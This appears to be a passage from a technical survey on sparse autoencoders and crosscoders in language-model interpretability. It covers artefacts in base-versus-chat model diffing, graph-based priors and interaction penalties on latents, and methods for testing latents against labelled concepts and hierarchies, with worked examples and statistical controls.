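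This basic "acausal" crosscoder reads every layer that it reconstructs, so good reconstruction is not evidence about how the model gets from one layer to the next. A transcoder instead reads layer l and predicts layer l + 1, so its latents summarise what one layer passes on to the next. Lindsey and colleagues also describe causal crosscoders, in which each latent reads one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones.

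On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss. Many latents pointed in noticeably different directions at different layers. The crosscoder still treats each of these latents as one feature because it matches features by when they are active, not by where they point. It therefore gives a latent the same strength at every layer by design, so that sameness cannot count as a finding.

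### False differences between two models

The same equations work if x₁ and x₂ come from two models reading the same text. Researchers often compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model that developers make from it by further training (fine-tuning). Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratio of the two decoder lengths separated the latents into three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, and most were not immediately interpretable.

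The loss itself encourages latents that are exclusive to one model. Suppose a latent has a decoder length of 3 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The penalty uses the sum, 3.1, so reducing the smaller length to zero lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, √(3² + 0.1²), the same change would lower it by less than 0.002. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that only the summed version produces exclusive latents.

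*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways a feature can appear "chat-only" in an L1 crosscoder when the base model also has it.

In Complete Shrinkage, the sparsity penalty reduces a latent's base-model decoder to zero even though the feature is present in the base model. Suppose a latent has strength 1 and the base model's activation contains b units of its direction. With a decoder length of n, the base model's part of the loss is (b − n)² + λn, which is smallest at n = b − λ/2, or at 0 if b is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature present in the base model at b = 0.08 gets a decoder length of exactly zero.

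The other is Latent Decoupling, in which two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. A shared latent with strength α and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2α. A chat-only and a base-only latent with the same directions and strengths have a penalty of α each and reconstruct the same activations, so the total loss is the same. Training can even favour the pair if the two models use a feature in overlapping but different contexts. Representing the feature accurately then takes three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for the contexts specific to each model. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss and leave one latent free to represent something else.

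To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a chat-only latent j and ask how much of its chat direction is present in each model. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β zⱼdⱼ − y‖²

over many tokens. To test for shrinkage, y is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. To test for decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of that activation. In both tests the result is the base model's β divided by the chat model's β. If the remainder has a β of 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.5 and the latent isn't exclusive. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if the shrinkage ratio was below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio below 0.5.

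Researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100.

| Latents, sorted by decoder length | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only and base-only pairs with nearly the same direction | 109 | 0 |

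Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more true differences in total. When Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 latents most specific to the chat model, more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder, at every threshold they used. They found the same pattern in two Llama models, and signs of both artefacts in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained.

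BatchTopK helps because it has no penalty that pushes decoder lengths towards zero, and because a decoupled pair takes up two of the k places where a shared latent takes one. But it has the opposite bias, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so BatchTopK may miss real differences. Selecting latents separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but did not increase the number that passed the test.

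An intervention experiment supports the earlier conclusion about decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured the gap between its predictions and the normal chat model's. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents into halves by how strongly their decoder lengths leaned toward the chat model. Near the start of a response, the more chat-leaning half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the less chat-leaning half closed more of the gap, so decoder length did not indicate which latents were important.

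Even a latent that passes may not be new to the chat model. In about 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes represent a concept identically but use it on different occasions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one with a new pattern of activity.

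### Reserving latents for one model

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem with exclusive latents, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated text. They reproduced the high activity on artificial data with 700 planted features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. They concluded that the cause was competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent can reduce the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much. To fix this, they gave about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents identical decoders in both models and a penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. These latents captured much of the variation common to both models, and the exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret.

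Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and fixed the exclusive latents in advance. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, if a latent is reserved for model A, its decoder vector for model B is held at zero throughout training. The researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, and the crosscoder will have that number even if the two models are identical. On artificial data with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder. It usually produced more false positives too, some of which were shared concepts.

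For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second, and a language model rated how similar the effects on the generated text were. Reserved latents got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, which is evidence for the design. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the reserved latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method for screening. They add that finding a direction in only one model does not mean that the other model lacks the concept.

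BatchTopK crosscoders can also miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add the difference between the models to the loss:

‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z′‖²

The latents designated as shared, 20% of the dictionary, are set to zero in z′, so the other 80% have to account for the difference. Across ten models fine-tuned to have particular habits or false beliefs, the latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths included some that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when added or subtracted. The researchers knew what the fine-tuning was meant to change, so this test is closer to having ground truth than a comparison of two released models is.

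### A prior from a graph

The priors so far concern which layer or model a latent belongs to. In the blog post *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) proposed a prior on which latents are active together. It extends the variational SAE, where a normal prior with covariance matrix Σ adds ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ to the loss. They build the precision matrix Σ⁻¹ from a graph in which each latent is a node and an edge with weight wᵢⱼ connects latents i and j if they should behave alike. The graph's Laplacian L has each latent's total edge weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else.

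If the precision is L + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε a small number, and the code z takes the place of the mean μ, the penalty is half of

zᵀ(L + εI)z = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² + ε‖z‖²

where the sum runs over the edges. To see this, note that an edge contributes w(zᵢ² + zⱼ²) through the diagonal of L and −2wzᵢzⱼ through the other entries, which add up to w(zᵢ − zⱼ)². The ε is necessary because L alone has no inverse and so does not define a proper normal distribution. The derivation also requires the encoder's variance to stay fixed. Li and colleagues suggest letting it shrink to zero, but that would make the full KL divergence infinite. For actual training they drop both ε and the randomness, and penalise only the differences between connected latents. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (2014) also uses a Gaussian prior to favour signals that vary smoothly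 over a graph, but learns the graph from the data.

Take three latents, with edges of weight 1 between the first and second and between the second and third:

| Code | Active latents | Graph penalty | Sum of strengths (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0² + 2² = 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2² + 2² = 8 | 2 |

The graph penalty is lowest when connected latents are all equally active or all inactive. In the table, the code with a single active latent has the highest graph penalty even though only the empty code is sparser, so the penalty can work against sparsity. It can also leave latents dead, since a connected group that never activates incurs no graph penalty. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, about 85% of latents were dead with the graph penalty, compared with about 93% with an ordinary L1 penalty, so the graph was not necessarily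 the cause.

A graph can also connect sentences instead of latents. *Structure-Aware Classification using Supervised Dictionary Learning* (2016) connects training examples and penalises differences between the codes of similar ones. This is a different prior with a different formula. If Z is a matrix with one row per sentence and one column per latent, the penalties are:

- tr(Z L Zᵀ) for a graph over latents, which compares columns of Z;
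- tr(Zᵀ L Z) for a graph over sentences, which compares rows of Z.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose two similar sentences both have the code (2, 2, 0). With the latent graph above, the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. With a graph that connects the two sentences, the penalty is 0 because their codes are identical. A sentence graph does not discourage sparse codes that similar sentences share. A penalty can also use several graphs at once. *Finding GEMS* (2018) describes a method with one Laplacian for the dimensions of the data and another for the training examples. The paper puts examples in columns, which swaps the two formulas above.

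In their post, Li and colleagues mix a graph over latents with a graph over examples. They describe a graph over latents, but they give Z one row per example and print tr(ZᵀLZ), which requires a graph over examples. Their pairwise formula compares columns, as a graph over latents requires, yet they computed the edges in their experiment from similarities between sentences, using a text-embedding model called E5. They do not explain how neighbouring sentences become neighbouring latents, so it is unclear which prior they tested. It is also unclear which network they trained, because the printed loss is for predicting layer l + 1 from layer l, but they say they used an acausal crosscoder.

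The post also proposes a "ladder SAE", a stack of ever smaller sparse codes in which each level has to reconstruct the one below. This is meant to give fine and coarse features separate latents. The post reports no results for this design.

### Interactions between latents

Researchers can calculate how latents combine inside the model instead of choosing in advance which ones are related. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of these interactions from the idea of a compact proof. Anyone can prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but someone who understands the model should be able to give a shorter proof. A crosscoder would help shorten the proof if one could calculate each latent's effect on the next layer separately and add up the results.

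The model's nonlinear parts prevent this. Each layer contains a block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and a typical neuron applies a function such as ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. If two latents contribute 2 and −1.5 to that sum, the neuron's output is ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately would give 2 and 0, for a total of 2.

For each token and neuron, the team behind the measure identifies the dominant latent i, the one with the largest contribution in absolute value. The interaction of another latent j with it is

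I(i, j) = (‖wₖ‖ / N) × |contribution of j to the input of neuron k|

where wₖ is the vector of the neuron's output weights and N is a normalising constant. The measure comes from an upper bound on the error, so it can be too high. If two latents contribute 2 and 1, ReLU(3) equals ReLU(2) + ReLU(1) and treating them separately causes no error, but the formula still records an interaction. The team compared it with Shapley–Taylor indices, an established but far more expensive way to measure interactions, and got similar results when removing latents.

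They then used the average contribution of the non-dominant latents as a penalty in training. The main experiment used a BatchTopK crosscoder with 1,536 latents on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied on average 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. The penalty could raise this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. When they kept only the dominant latent at each neuron of the second layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty.

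The increase from 30% to 60% shows that dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well can differ greatly in how much their latents interact. Strong interactions in an ordinary crosscoder may therefore come from its choice of latents. Weak interactions after training with the penalty are also not evidence that the model computes with independent features.

Written descriptions predicted where latents were active about as well with the penalty as without it. The measure also grouped the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. Given a few descriptions from a cluster, GPT-4o picked the remaining member out of five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. This suggests that latents with strong interactions tend to be related in meaning, even though no graph specified which ones the crosscoder should connect. However, the formula covers only MLPs, not the attention layers that move information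 between tokens. The proof that motivated it is also not yet possible, because the error bounds for a whole model are too loose to guarantee anything about its performance.

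## Testing whether features match known categories

A structured prior can make latents group together, but researchers need labels from outside the SAE to test whether a group, or a single latent, corresponds to a category people would recognise. For example, they can take texts labelled as French or not French and check whether some latent is active on the French texts and inactive on the rest. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will nearly always contain one that seems to fit, which is why much of the method consists of precautions against chance matches.

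### The procedure

A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose the concepts and label the examples before looking at any latents.
2. Remove duplicate texts and split the examples into a training part and a test part.
3. Using only the training part, select the latent that best matches each concept and the strength above which it counts as active.
4. On the test part, calculate the latent's precision and recall.
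5. Give a supervised probe and the model's own neurons the same two parts, and compare the scores.

Labels must be chosen before examining the latents, because someone who reads a latent's strongest examples and then names what they have in common will find a good match for almost any latent, at least on those examples. Latents must also be selected using only training data at every stage. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed test texts that also occurred in training. It tuned its classifiers by holding out a fifth of the training data at a time, and selected the latents again for each split.

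Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, define the two scores as follows. If A is the set of examples with the concept and F the set on which the latent is active, then

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F|

recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs on instances of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), but a middling F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

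High precision with low recall means the latent is too narrow. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues had a precision of 81%, but it missed the prefix "al-", which had its own latent. Splitting and absorption both produce this pattern. The pattern is evidence against the claim that one latent represents the whole concept, but not necessarily against the SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that an SAE can contain information about a concept even if no latent is active on every example of it.

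High recall with low precision means the latent is too broad. For example, a latent for countries is active on every mention of France, but also on mentions of Spain and Peru. A broad latent may represent a more general concept that includes the one being tested, or it may respond to several unrelated things. Reading the false positives usually shows which.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of Arabic tokens and 1% of all others. On a balanced test set, its precision is 99%. On ordinary text with 0.13% Arabic, as in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, its precision is about 10%, because nearly all the tokens are non-Arabic and the latent is active on 1% of those. Researchers who test on balanced data should therefore report the false-positive rate or recalculate precision for natural text.

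The two comparisons in the last step help locate a failure. A supervised probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that learns from the labels which direction in the full activation best predicts the concept. If the probe fails as well as the latents, the layer may not represent the concept linearly, which would leave little for the SAE to find. If the probe succeeds but no latent does, the layer contains the information but the SAE has not isolated it. If the best single neuron matches the concept as well as the best latent, the SAE offers no improvement over neurons for that concept.

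### How good the best useless latent looks

Suppose that none of an SAE's 65,536 latents has anything to do with a concept, and that a researcher has 100 examples with the concept and 100 without. If each latent is active on a random half of the examples, its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The largest of 65,536 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best latent will reach about 50 + 4.3 × 3.5 ≈ 65% accuracy. On 200 new examples, its expected accuracy is 50%.

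Adding examples reduces the problem more than removing latents does. With 2,000 balanced examples, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points and the best useless latent reaches only about 55%. Halving the number of latents to 32,768 lowers the original 65% by about half a point.

Real latents are neither independent nor active half of the time. If a useless latent is active on only 10 of the 200 examples, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so it is less likely to score far above chance by luck. Correlated latents also provide fewer independent chances of a high score. A researcher can measure the effect of luck by shuffling the labels, repeating the entire selection and recording the best score. The typical best score over many shuffles is what luck alone would produce with these latents and texts.

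The same inflation arises when a researcher chooses among SAEs, layers or thresholds, and it is hard to avoid completely. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they used test scores to decide which SAEs and how many latents to study. They call this a slight leakage, and it probably had little effect because they relied on trends across many datasets.

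### Sparse probing

The usual form of this test is sparse probing, which predicts a label from only a few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the version in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. SAEBench encodes labelled texts with the SAE, picks the k latents that are most informative about the label, and trains a logistic regression on those k alone. With k = 1, the score measures how well a single latent predicts the concept. The original version covers 5 tasks. A larger variant covers 113 and reports accuracy, F1 and AUC on held-out texts. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

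Typical scores are well above chance but far from perfect. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one SAE for Gemma 2-2B had an average AUC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five. The increase suggests that many of the 113 labels correspond to several latents. These scores are hard to interpret without a control, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored only 3–8% lower than fully trained ones with five latents.

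Researchers also have to decide how to turn a text with many tokens into one score per latent. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, by which point the model has read the whole text. *AbsTopK* (2025) averaged each latent over all tokens, which worked slightly better than taking the maximum. A latent that responds to a single word in the middle of a text can do well with averaging but fail completely when only the last token is used.

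A latent can get a good probing score without representing the label, because logistic regression can give it a negative weight. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the single latent that best predicted whether a historical figure was male, they found one for references to women. That latent would have a precision near zero for "male", which is one more reason to report precision and recall alongside the probe's score.

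### SAE probes against ordinary probes

The 113 tasks come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested whether SAEs help with a practical job. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through Gemma 2-9B and took the last token's activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods that used the full activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

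Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's available methods would improve results. For each task, their hypothetical practitioner chooses the method with the best validation score, then measures its AUC on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

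Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no average advantage when they reduced the training set to as few as 2 examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. They tested these harder conditions because a small set of meaningful latents might protect a probe from overfitting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so for this test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better. The SAE probe also often generalised worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

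Much of an apparent improvement in SAE probes disappeared when the baselines improved too. On a subset of the tasks, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

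These results are strong evidence about how useful the latents are, but weaker evidence about whether they are real. A probe on the full activation has all the information in that layer, while an SAE loses some of it in reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and it was inactive on the French phrase. It had excellent recall for the English phrase but poor recall for the concept of a living room, and a test in English alone could not have shown the difference. Another latent distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely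 to end in one. The held-out test data had the same pattern, so splitting the data did not reveal the problem. Only new data from a different source, or a look at what else activates the latent, can expose this kind of match.

### Labels with more support

The labels in sparse probing are mostly categories that people find natural. Makelov and colleagues wanted labels that existing evidence suggested the model computes. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small usually completes with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this and found that it relies on three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first.

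They built a supervised dictionary from these labels. To get the vector for "the other name is Mary", they averaged a component's activations over all sentences where this is true and subtracted the average over all sentences. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. The approximation was accurate enough for the model to complete the sentences, which supports the choice of attributes. The dictionary serves as a reference for what an SAE could achieve on this task, since each entry matches its label perfectly by definition.

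Many SAE latents had an F1 above 0.8 for some description in terms of the three attributes. A description could also combine attributes, such as a certain name in a certain position, or cover a group of names. Makelov and colleagues call this part exploratory. Choosing the best-fitting of many descriptions raises the scores by luck, just as choosing the best of many latents does. They also point out that an SAE could have one latent for every combination of both names and their order. With 200 possible names, a latent for one combination in which the other name is Mary would have a precision of 1 for "the other name is Mary" but a recall of about 0.25%. The SAE would reconstruct the sentences almost perfectly and still fail the test for each attribute.

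Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, took their labels from a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word with several meanings, such as "space" for the universe and "space" for a gap between teeth. They used 1,112 pairs, and the shared word has the same meaning in half of them. For each sentence, they found the latent most active on that word. The two sentences should have the same most active latent when the word's meaning is the same in both, and not otherwise.

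The table gives their scores for publicly available SAEs. Specificity, calculated here from accuracy and recall, is the share of different-meaning pairs whose top latents differ. The last two rows are reference points.

| SAE | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
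| Gemma 2-2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Top latent depends only on the word | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Top latent is random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

F1 is misleading here, although Minegishi and colleagues recommend either accuracy or F1 as the safer summary. An SAE whose top latent was the same regardless of meaning would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than two of the three real SAEs. Accuracy is more informative, and with 1,112 pairs its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the accuracy scores for Pythia and Gemma are barely distinguishable from guessing. Even in GPT-2 small, 62% of the pairs with different meanings had the same top latent.

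The SAEs may have latents for individual meanings despite low specificity, because a latent for the word itself may be stronger than the latent for its meaning. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most active latent sometimes reflects something unrelated. For three ambiguous words, they looked at which output tokens the top latents promote. These included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for "space" as the universe, and "occupied" and "vacated" for "space" as a gap. Comparing all active latents, rather than only the most active one, would be a fairer test.

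A word's role in the sentence is harder still. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested latents against pairs of a word and a syntactic position. All their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. This gives 159 pairs, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". They compared three kinds of SAE on three language models and three embedding models, which are models that turn a text into a single vector:

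- a TopK SAE, trained as usual;
- a supervised SAE, with an extra loss that ties each latent to one of the pairs;
- a constructed SAE, whose weights they calculated from a formula instead of training them.

The formula assumes that the activation is a sum over the word-position pairs, where each pair contributes the product of a word vector and a position vector. For each pair, Zhang and McCoy measured how often its latent was more active on a sentence containing the pair than on one without it. The TopK SAEs scored 94% to 98% on the language models and 73% to 93% on the embedding models. The supervised SAEs scored at least 97%, and the constructed ones at least 95%.

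The high scores for the constructed SAEs show that latents for these pairs are possible, and that ordinary training does not always produce them as cleanly. The scores are weaker evidence that a latent separates subjects from objects. A latent that responds equally to "actor" in both positions would still score about 99% for "actor as subject", because only about 1 in 77 sentences without "actor" as subject has it as object. Its precision would be only 50%. Testing the role itself would require comparing sentences that contain the same words in swapped positions.

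### Clusters and heat maps

So far the evidence has come from when latents are active, but their decoder directions can also provide evidence. A common method is to calculate the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents from several categories, such as animals and tools. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A heat map then shows the similarities as colours, with the latents sorted by category. If latents in the same category have similar directions, bright squares appear along the diagonal, which is called a block-diagonal pattern.

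The categories must not come from the similarities themselves. An algorithm that sorts latents by similarity will produce some bright squares even from random vectors, because it puts similar rows side by side. Categories chosen in advance avoid this, but small heat maps can still show blocks by luck. The remedy is a shuffled-label control:

1. Subtract the average similarity between categories from the average similarity within them.
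2. Reassign the category labels at random, leaving the directions as they are, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

Five items can be split into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways. Even a perfect pattern would therefore arise by chance one time in ten, so a heat map of five items can't give convincing evidence.

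Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran a much larger test on an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B. They grouped the latents using only data on which ones were active within the same 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. When they split the latents into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. They then grouped the latents again by the similarity of their decoder directions. Agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's activity group from its direction. Its accuracy on latents left out of training was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

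This rules out luck, but the effect could still be small. With thousands of latents, shuffled agreement varies so little that even a weak relation would be many standard deviations above the shuffled mean. The relation could also arise without any categories in the model. If all activations on code share some component, every latent that helps to reconstruct them may carry a bit of it. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

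"The Geometry of Concepts" found less structure among small groups of features than at larger scales. It searched the decoder directions for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". The first search found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, irrelevant properties, especially word length, obscured the pattern. Removing these with linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most, made the parallelograms much clearer. But the method uses the labels, and with more dimensions than examples it can separate even arbitrary groups. A fair control would shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis after each shuffle, or test the method on word pairs that were not used to fit it.

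A pattern can pass a shuffled-label test because of word length rather than meaning. If country names are longer than the names of their capitals, the two may form separate blocks for that reason alone. Shuffling the labels would remove the difference in length along with the difference in meaning, so the real pattern would still pass. Shuffling labels only among words of similar length would control for length.

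### When the labels may be at fault

All of these tests depend on the labels being a reasonable standard. A language model learns to predict text and may not divide the world as people do, so a mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. If no latent matches "bird", the SAE may have missed the model's feature for birds, or the model may not have one.

A supervised probe can only partly show whether a model has a feature for a concept. If the probe detects the concept easily, the information is at least present in the activations, but the probe may be combining other features. In a network that stores colour and shape separately, a probe can detect blue squares perfectly by adding the two and applying a threshold. An SAE without a "blue square" latent would describe this network correctly. The attributes used by Makelov and colleagues are a better standard because other evidence suggests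 that the model uses them, though the researchers concede that they still imposed these attributes themselves.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) plants features in artificial activations, so the labels are correct by construction. Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. SAEs can therefore fall short of probes even when the labels are perfect. The benchmark does not measure how much of the gap in real language models comes from the SAEs rather than from wrong labels.

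Another test compares the SAE with the activations it was trained on, using the same human labels for both. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used categories from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each member was. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. They grouped words by the overlap between their sets of active latents, and again by the cosine similarity of the model's ordinary vectors. Both methods recovered the human categories to some extent, but in many settings the best result with latents was worse than the best with ordinary vectors. If the model simply didn't represent human categories, the ordinary vectors should have done badly too. Neither method reproduced the typicality ratings, which may well be the wrong standard for the model.

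A large taxonomy such as WordNet, which arranges English words from general to specific, could supply thousands of labels created without SAEs in mind. Such comparisons seem to be rare. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) observe that tests against a known hierarchy typically use small synthetic datasets. Their evaluation uses images and does not compare against a reference hierarchy.

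Dataset labels can also simply be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the sentences where the two differed did look ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels more often than logistic regression did. This comparison favours the latent, because the new labels there are the opposite of the old ones. A classifier that has learned the old labels well must therefore score badly, while random guessing would score 50%. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

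## Testing whether features form a hierarchy

A match with a known category concerns a single latent, whereas a hierarchy concerns how latents relate. If an SAE has "labrador" as a child of "dog", four things should be true:

- Everything that activates the "labrador" latent is a dog.
- The two latents share a meaning and don't merely occur in the same texts.
- "Labrador" and its siblings, such as "poodle", divide the parent's cases among themselves.
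- The "dog" latent stays active on labradors.

Most published scores measure only some of these, and a pair of latents can do well on one and fail another.

### Activation coverage

The usual score is activation coverage:

coverage = (tokens on which both latents are active) / (tokens on which the child is active)

Researchers accept a pair of latents as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Low coverage is ambiguous, because feature absorption lowers coverage even when the two latents are related.

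Cao and colleagues show that high coverage can also be misleading. In their Tree SAEs for GPT-2 small, one latent was active on 20% of test tokens but had no recognisable meaning. Its decoder direction lay close to the direction in which activations vary most. Most of the narrower, interpretable latents paired with it as children had a coverage of 1.

Cao and colleagues attribute this overlap to the parent's frequent activity, but frequent activity alone doesn't explain it. Suppose a child is active on 1,000 tokens. An unrelated parent that is active on 20% of all tokens would overlap with it on about 200 of them, with a standard deviation of about 13, so an overlap of 1,000 is not due to chance. It could come from the Tree SAE's gate, which lets a child be active only when its assigned parent is. The parent could also respond to some very general property that all of the child's tokens happen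 to have. Neither would show that the two latents share a meaning.

Another parent latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three latents had full coverage with it. Two were special cases, including one for "Monday", but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activity above zero. The gate can't fully explain such cases, because Cao and colleagues found an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate.

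Taking the strength of the activity into account may not solve this problem. Cao and colleagues compared four ways of finding children, which either correlated the latents' strengths or recorded only whether they were active, with or without scaling by each latent's maximum. Recording activity without scaling worked best, and correlating scaled strengths worked worst. However, they judged the four methods by their own score, which also has problems.

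### The reconstruction condition

That score adds a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. Let d\* be the direction of the child's concept in activation space, and d_c and d_p the decoder directions of the child and the parent, all with length 1. Then

reconstruction score = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

The score is high only if both latents contribute to the child's concept. In the earlier example, a labrador has the activation (1, 1), so d\* is (0.71, 0.71). The decoder directions for "dog", (1, 0), and "labrador", (0, 1), each have an inner product of 0.71 with d\*, so the pair scores 0.71. If the parent's decoder direction is orthogonal to d\*, the pair scores 0, regardless of the parent's coverage.

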